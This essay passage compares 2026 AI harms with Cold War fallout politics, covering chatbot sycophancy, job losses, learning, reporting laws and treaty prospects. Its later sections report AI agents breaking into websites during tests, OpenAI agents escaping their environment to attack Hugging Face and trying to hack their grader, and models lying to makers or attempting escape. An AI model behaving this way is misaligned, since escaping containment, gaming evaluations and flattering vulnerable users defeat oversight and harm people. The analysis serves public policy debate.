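Only OpenAI has the conversations, and percentages from a single month can't show a trend. Weekly figures would be far more useful. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, then withdrew it within days. If signs of delusion rose and fell with the update, chance or an outside cause would be an unlikely explanation. Independent researchers could check this quickly if OpenAI gave them the data.

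Without the company's help, researchers could ask users to donate their conversations, which ChatGPT lets people download. This is similar to asking families to mail in baby teeth, although a chat history is much more private and the volunteers might differ from other users. The researchers would also need a comparison group of similar people who don't use chatbots, and information about both groups' mental health from before the users started.

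An experiment can avoid some of these problems. In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to different ways of using ChatGPT, such as text or voice, and followed them for four weeks. People who spent more time with it ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the reverse.

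Suicide is too rare to study this way. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. A one-year study would need around 12 million chatbot users and as many non-users to have a good chance of detecting a 10% increase among users. Researchers trying to count cancers from fallout have the same problem.

### Missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs, according to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). The two organizations attribute the gap to hires that employers never made, not to layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause.

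Outsiders can check much of this, because the government publishes employment statistics every month. The trend is the weak point. If there are 35 million white-collar jobs and the trend overestimates their growth by half a percentage point a year, that error alone would have produced a gap of nearly 1.2 million jobs since the start of 2020.

The decline itself also has other explanations. Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic, and interest rates rose steeply from 2022. The decline began in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, when few employers could have replaced much work with it. AI is a more plausible cause of the recent losses than of the early ones.

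A better test compares workers whose jobs AI can do with colleagues whose jobs it can't. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford did this with payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell 13% relative to less exposed ones, after the researchers allowed for changes that affected a whole firm. This is much stronger evidence than a departure from a trend. But many of the exposed workers are programmers, whose employers had other reasons to stop hiring, and the records belong to a private payroll company.

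To settle the question, researchers would need to know when each firm started using AI and for which tasks, and then compare its hiring with that of similar firms that started later. Employers have that information but few reasons to share it, and applicants who never get an interview can't tell whether AI was the reason. Even if researchers found a clear drop in hiring, the harm would differ from that of strontium-90 in bone, which benefited nobody. The money a firm saves on junior staff goes to its owners or customers, and some of it pays for jobs elsewhere.

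### Effects on learning

Parents care about their children's education almost as much as their health, so evidence that AI damages learning could have a wide effect, but there is little so far. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Education Week, 2026) reports that a Stanford review in November 2026 found only 52 of 1,686 papers, about 3%, could test cause and effect. In those studies, students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

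*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports one of the clearest experiments, with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some practised maths with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot improved practice scores by 48%, but when the students then took an exam without AI, those who had practised with it scored 17% lower than those who had worked without a chatbot. Students who had used the hints version did about as well as those with no chatbot.

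The same technology can harm learning or leave it unchanged, depending on how students use it, which makes its effects much more complicated than those of strontium-90. A national fall in test scores would also prove little about AI's effect on learning, because average maths scores in the United States peaked in 2013, long before ChatGPT, and schools later closed during the pandemic.

Learning is still the easiest of the three effects to study independently. Schools already have the test scores, and researchers can run experiments without asking an AI company. They would need to assign whole classes at random, follow them for years instead of weeks, and test them without AI at the end. They would also need students who don't use AI at home, who are getting hard to find. The scientists who collected baby teeth in St. Louis also had to hurry, because teeth with little exposure to fallout were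 becoming scarce.

### Incident databases and duties to report

Several organisations keep lists of AI harms. The best known is the AI Incident Database, whose editors collect reports, mostly from the news, and group them by event. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a similar monitor that searches the news automatically.

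These lists show what kinds of harm occur, but they are a poor guide to how often. A rise in recorded incidents could mean more harm, more use of AI or more press interest. A similar database in 1954 would have covered the Lucky Dragon at length and probably omitted the fisherman from the Hime Maru, who fell ill nearly half a century later. Today's lists also omit jobs that employers never advertised because of AI.

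Laws could fill some of these gaps by requiring companies to report what journalists can't see. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents, including deaths that a model indirectly led to. The code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic signed gives them ten days to report a death after they learn that their model was involved. The reports go to the AI Office in confidence, so the public can't count them. A company also has to conclude that its model was involved before it must report a death, and OpenAI denies such involvement in court.

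California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". The term covers deaths or injuries from a loss of control over a model, and some kinds of deception by models, but not a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot. It probably doesn't cover the break-ins during Anthropic's tests either, since they injured nobody and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The state's first public summary is due in 2027 and will be anonymized. Until then, the public will learn about incidents mainly from journalists, lawsuits and companies that choose to disclose them.

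California's SB 243 may eventually provide something closer to the monthly readings of strontium-90 in milk. From July 2027, companies that run companion chatbots must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services, and the office will publish the data. Because the data will count referrals, a company that gets better at detecting users in crisis will appear to have more of them.

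## Whether AI harms could lead to an agreement

In writing on AI risk, a warning shot is an event that does limited harm and makes a much larger future danger credible. Many people who want governments to limit AI development expect little to happen without one, and some openly hope for one. Fallout is only a partly encouraging precedent. A treaty did follow the harm, but it took more than nine years and let the weapons programmes continue.

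### When harm has led to treaties

The fastest example is Chernobyl. The Soviet reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and two days later workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout, so the Soviet government had to admit the accident. Within five months the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had two treaties ready, one on warning other countries of accidents and one on helping them. An accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania seven years earlier had caused great alarm but led to no treaty. Very little radiation escaped, and American regulators could fix the faults they found without other countries' help.

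Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol only two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer in 1985. The UN's environment programme had already begun preparing for an agreement, and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes for the gases that did the damage. COVID-19 did far more harm than Chernobyl, but governments took over three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which has no means of enforcement and does not include the United States.

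These cases suggest that a harm is more likely to lead to a treaty when its cause is clear, it crosses borders, a trusted institution already exists, a solution is ready, and the most important governments have compatible interests.

In March 1954 the cause of the fallout was clear and the harm had crossed borders, but most of the other conditions for an agreement were missing. The UN set up its radiation committee the following year, in response to the dispute over fallout. The United States showed in 1957 that it could test underground, and the American and Soviet leaders did not want the same treaty until 1963. Harm can therefore help create the missing conditions, given enough time. Some of these conditions may also be unnecessary, since three governments negotiated the test ban among themselves and no international body runs it.

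The list is easier to use in hindsight than in advance. With five conditions and only a handful of cases, an analyst can explain almost any outcome, and it is hard to tell whether governments have compatible interests until they sign an agreement.

The AI break-ins of 2026 had a clear cause, and at least one crossed a border, when an American company's agent got around the restrictions on an Australian government website. But no international body has both the technical staff and the trust of the American and Chinese governments. The two governments are also competing to build the technology, and there is no agreed solution.

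### Why a warning might fail

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book, argues that AI far more capable than humans would kill everyone. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the book's website, is pessimistic about the effect of warning shots. It says people used to predict that the world would take notice if an AI ever lied to its makers or tried to escape. Models then did both in laboratory tests, and humanity responded with "a collective shrug". According to the page, each new attempt is only slightly more serious than the last, so it doesn't seem newsworthy.

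A disaster might also teach people the wrong lesson. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that an AI capable of defeating humanity would not make a clumsy mistake first, so any disaster that people survive will probably come from a weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could argue that the real danger is AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build better defences. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies could say that a smarter model would have detected the trick.

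Edward Teller made a similar argument when he promised that more tests would produce clean bombs. His promise had some substance, and so does the AI companies' argument, because defenders can use AI to find and repair weaknesses before attackers do. Such arguments are hard to answer because they can be partly true and still be used to justify continuing tests or AI development indefinitely.

The worst disasters may also be the hardest to attribute. Anthropic could match its models' runs to particular break-ins because it had the records. After a pandemic, investigators would have to show that someone had made the virus with AI's help, and identify the model. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that risky research on viruses continued largely unrestricted afterwards, although nobody could rule out a laboratory leak.

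"Shrug" was a fair description in August 2025 but a less accurate one in 2026, when two companies paused some work and officials on two continents opened inquiries. The point about wrong lessons has held up better, because most changes after the break-ins concerned how to contain models during tests.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* allows that a minor disaster could lead to a ban if officials were already prepared to use it. Its example is the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the United States carried out an invasion of Iraq that some officials had already wanted. The test ban is a happier example. After the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev chose a treaty that their diplomats had been drafting for years.

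### Acting before a disaster

In *Britain’s place in the new world order*, Cooper (2026), then Britain's foreign secretary, listed AI among the dangers facing the country. According to The Next Web's *UK’s Cooper warns of an AI ‘Hiroshima’ and calls for global rules*, she wrote that nuclear agreements came only after the world had seen Hiroshima, and that "We cannot afford to wait for an AI equivalent of Hiroshima before we act." She wanted the United States and China to help set international limits.

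The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed more than 100,000 people, but talks on international control of atomic energy failed in the late 1940s. The Limited Test Ban Treaty came 18 years after the bombings, following a campaign against fallout that began when 23 fishermen fell sick. The size of a disaster is evidently a poor guide to whether governments will agree. This supports Cooper's advice not to wait for a large disaster.

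Officials have already reacted to AI models that had not yet hurt anyone. In spring 2026 Anthropic held back a model called Mythos because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. By May the White House was considering a working group to oversee the testing of powerful models before release. *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026), a statement from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called Mythos a "wakeup call". That July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that politicians in London increasingly wanted the government to recognise AI formally as a security threat.

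Self-interest may also push politicians toward an agreement. They can survive most disasters, but they would die with everyone else if AI killed all of humanity, so those who understand the danger should want to prevent it. The Cold War only partly supports this argument. Leaders in Washington and Moscow knew that a nuclear war could kill them, and in 1959 most Americans named war as the country's most urgent problem. Both governments still kept building weapons because each feared falling behind the other.

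One advantage of waiting for evidence is that good rules become easier to design. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), admits that designing them was difficult while AI's radical effects were still in the future. The test ban negotiators similarly benefited from years of work on what instruments could detect.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Some critics think the comparison with nuclear weapons is a mistake. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons. AI is useful for almost everything, whereas nuclear technology has few uses and the most important is a weapon. Nobody can build a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium, but AI has no ingredient that governments can control so tightly. They can restrict advanced chips, but smugglers evade the restrictions and programmers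 keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips. Lastly, even one crude bomb changes a country's position in the world, while the value of AI increases gradually with its quality.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that private companies lead AI development. In 2023, companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two. Inspectors can tell nuclear fuel for a power station from material for a bomb, but the same AI model might help to design a medicine or a nerve agent. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it for anyone to download.

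These are good arguments against an agreement modelled on the rules that keep most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, but they are weaker against the comparison with the test ban. The 1963 treaty limited where countries that already had the bomb could explode it, and took no weapons or materials from anyone. Klyman and Piliero themselves recommend restricting behaviour when governments can't contain a technology. One of their models is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to keep their warships from making dangerous manoeuvres near each other.

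The differences still matter, and some make an AI agreement much harder than the test ban was.

| Feature | Fallout from atmospheric tests | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Almost all strontium-90 came from bombs, but nobody could trace a particular cancer to it | Company records link models to break-ins; the causes of deaths and job losses are in dispute |
| Reach | Everyone, without consent | Over a billion users, mostly by choice, and some bystanders |
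| Number of actors | Three governments, then four from 1960 | A few leading companies, mainly in the United States and China, with many others behind them |
| Detection from afar | Easy | Large data centers are visible, but the work inside them is not |
| Cost of stopping | Modest once countries could test underground | Enormous, for companies and perhaps for countries |
| Substitute that spares the main activity | Underground testing | Several partial ones |

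The number of actors matters more for some dangers than for others. Fallout dropped sharply after 1963 even though France and China kept testing in the atmosphere. An agreement among the largest AI companies could similarly reduce ordinary harms even if other companies didn't join. It would help much less against a danger that one company could cause by losing control of a powerful system. If ten developers each had a 90% chance of keeping their promises, independently of one another, the chance that all ten would keep them would be only about 35%.

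Detection is probably the biggest obstacle. The test ban needed no inspectors, because instruments in other countries could detect atmospheric tests. No instrument in Virginia can show whether a data center in China is training a new model or answering customers' questions. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, as some bank supervisors have. Khrushchev never offered more than three inspections a year, and he had withdrawn the offer by July 1963. An AI agreement between the United States and China might require Chinese companies to accept inspectors every day, or at least inspectors whom the Americans trusted.

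AI also involves much more money than atmospheric testing did. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's plans to sell shares would value the company at more than $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking new investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The AEC had weapons laboratories to protect, but it had no shareholders. Unlike AI, atmospheric tests gave the public nothing to use at home or at work, so few people had a personal reason to want them to continue.

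### What could take the place of underground testing

Underground testing let governments stop contaminating milk while they continued developing bombs. The nearest equivalents for AI are sealed environments for testing agents, separate chatbots for teenagers, and filters that block dangerous requests. Mowshowitz, a critic who thinks the companies are far too optimistic, accepts in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones. If he is right, companies could prevent many of the harms now in the news without slowing down.

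Keeping the most powerful models inside the company would be an even closer parallel. A model that worked only on building its successor, on computers with no outside connection, would not talk to teenagers or break into websites, but it might still speed up AI development more than a model sold to the public. Amodei says he was convinced that the industry must slow down by AI's growing ability to build the next generation and by the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. A rule that dealt only with the attack would leave his first concern unaddressed, much as the 1963 treaty let the arms race continue.

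The parallel with underground testing has limits. A well-sealed test environment could also stop a much more dangerous model from escaping, whereas testing bombs underground did nothing to make nuclear war less likely. Governments never had to sell their bombs, but AI companies need customers to pay for their research, so they can't keep all their models sealed off for long. Containment also wouldn't protect people whose jobs AI can do. Employers use the models because they work as intended, and the only complete remedy for that kind of harm is to use AI less.

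Legislators will face this choice if they take up the proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026). He suggests a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside the companies. It would also set a speed limit to keep AI from taking over its own development, and control the overall pace of progress. Congress could pass the requirements for assessments and audits, announce that it had dealt with the problem, and drop the limits on speed. That would resemble the outcome of 1963, when governments gave up atmospheric tests but kept the weapons laboratories well funded.

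### The response in 2026

Local votes on data centers are the closest voters have come to restricting AI. On 3 November 2026, they sided against the industry in nearly all of 41 measures in 10 states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* reports that opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. People can connect these problems with their own households, as they could with strontium-90 in milk.

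A company can fix the local problems its data centers cause while continuing to develop AI. It can pay for its own power station, use less water, or build in another county. Similarly, the United States held its largest nuclear tests in the Pacific, far from most American voters. If enough places refuse data centers, AI development could slow, but that would be a side effect of votes about local problems.

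The Democrats won both houses of Congress the same day, after candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* argues that AI decided few votes outside some local races, but that strong legislation has become much more likely. President Trump would still have to sign it. An issue can affect a law without deciding elections, since few Americans in 1963 gave fallout as their main reason for wanting a test ban.

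Trump has so far preferred promises. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The one-page accord commits the companies to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by their boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Basu presents the accord as Washington's answer to an alarming series of safety failures, and it came only ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The disclosures evidently had some effect, but the accord looks more like the 1958 moratorium than the 1963 treaty, because the companies can abandon their promises as easily as Khrushchev abandoned his.

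Two weeks before the signing, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the AI industry should police itself at all. He agreed with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race. A leader gives up less by slowing down if everyone else has to slow down too. The Soviet halt to testing in March 1958 was similarly self-serving, but it still helped bring about the moratorium.

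On the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan answered on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. In 1959 Harold Brown suggested limiting the size of underground nuclear tests. Other countries could have roughly checked that limit by measuring how much the ground shook, but they could check a model's perplexity only with the company's cooperation.

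Neither company proposed to stop. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He did delay training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's strategy of setting a good example requires it to stay near the front, which encourages other companies to go faster. It is still remarkable that the developers are asking for limits, since the AEC opposed a test ban for years.

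American and Chinese leaders have agreed on less. In September they arranged a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. After they met again in November, Trump said "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America reported an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, though neither government put it in writing. The United States and the Soviet Union also set up a hotline in 1963, less than two months before they signed the test ban, but it is a weak precedent because they had already spent five years negotiating the ban.

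A modest agreement may be easier to reach. NUS Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* describes a proposed global compact in which governments would define extreme risks together, adopt minimum safeguards and prepare a joint response. The compact would not limit how fast anyone develops AI, so the United States and China could accept it without giving up much. For the same reason, it might do little about the dangers that worry Amodei.

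### Whether today's harms are evidence of larger dangers

Fallout showed that nuclear tests were contaminating people, and those who feared nuclear war could use it to gain support. But it was not evidence of how likely war was, because the tests would have put strontium-90 in milk whether war was close or impossible.

Amodei thinks the break-ins by AI agents are different. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and cost little. But the agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He argues that a more capable group with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such agents might be able to take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

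How much the break-ins should change anyone's mind depends on how surprising they would be if AI were going to turn out safe. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that developers will eventually lose control of their models. If such break-ins are three times as likely in a world where that happens as in one where it doesn't, the estimate should rise to 25%. If they are equally likely in both, it should stay at 10%. Similarly, a reading of strontium-90 should not have changed anyone's estimate of the risk of war.

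Sceptics can say that the break-ins would be nearly as likely either way. In most cases, testers had told the models to hack something, and Anthropic's newer models were less reckless when it tested them in a simulation. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to explain this way, because the agents broke out of their environment and pursued a goal nobody had given them. It is some evidence that current methods can fail in the way that would matter most with a stronger model, but no evidence of how soon such a model will arrive or whether its developers will have fixed the problem by then.

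Deaths after conversations with chatbots are weaker evidence. They may show that companies release products whose behaviour they can't fully control, and *If Anyone Builds It* notes that models kept flattering vulnerable users months after the first widely reported cases. But a flattering chatbot has no plan, and a company might stop the flattery without learning how to control a system that has a plan. Lost jobs are evidence that AI is becoming more capable, but capability is only part of what would make it dangerous.

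This reasoning assumes that the larger danger is a sudden catastrophe. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* compares AI to a nuclear winter rather than a nuclear war, with damage spreading gradually through connected systems as disinformation and distrust accumulate. On that view, today's harms are the beginning of the larger danger, and an agreement that reduced them would address the main problem.

The events of 2026 are awkward for people who fear a loss of control over AI. The clearest popular votes against the industry were about electricity, water and air, issues that provide no evidence about whether anyone can control a powerful AI. The attack on Hugging Face is much better evidence on that question, but few people outside the industry had any reason to feel affected by it.
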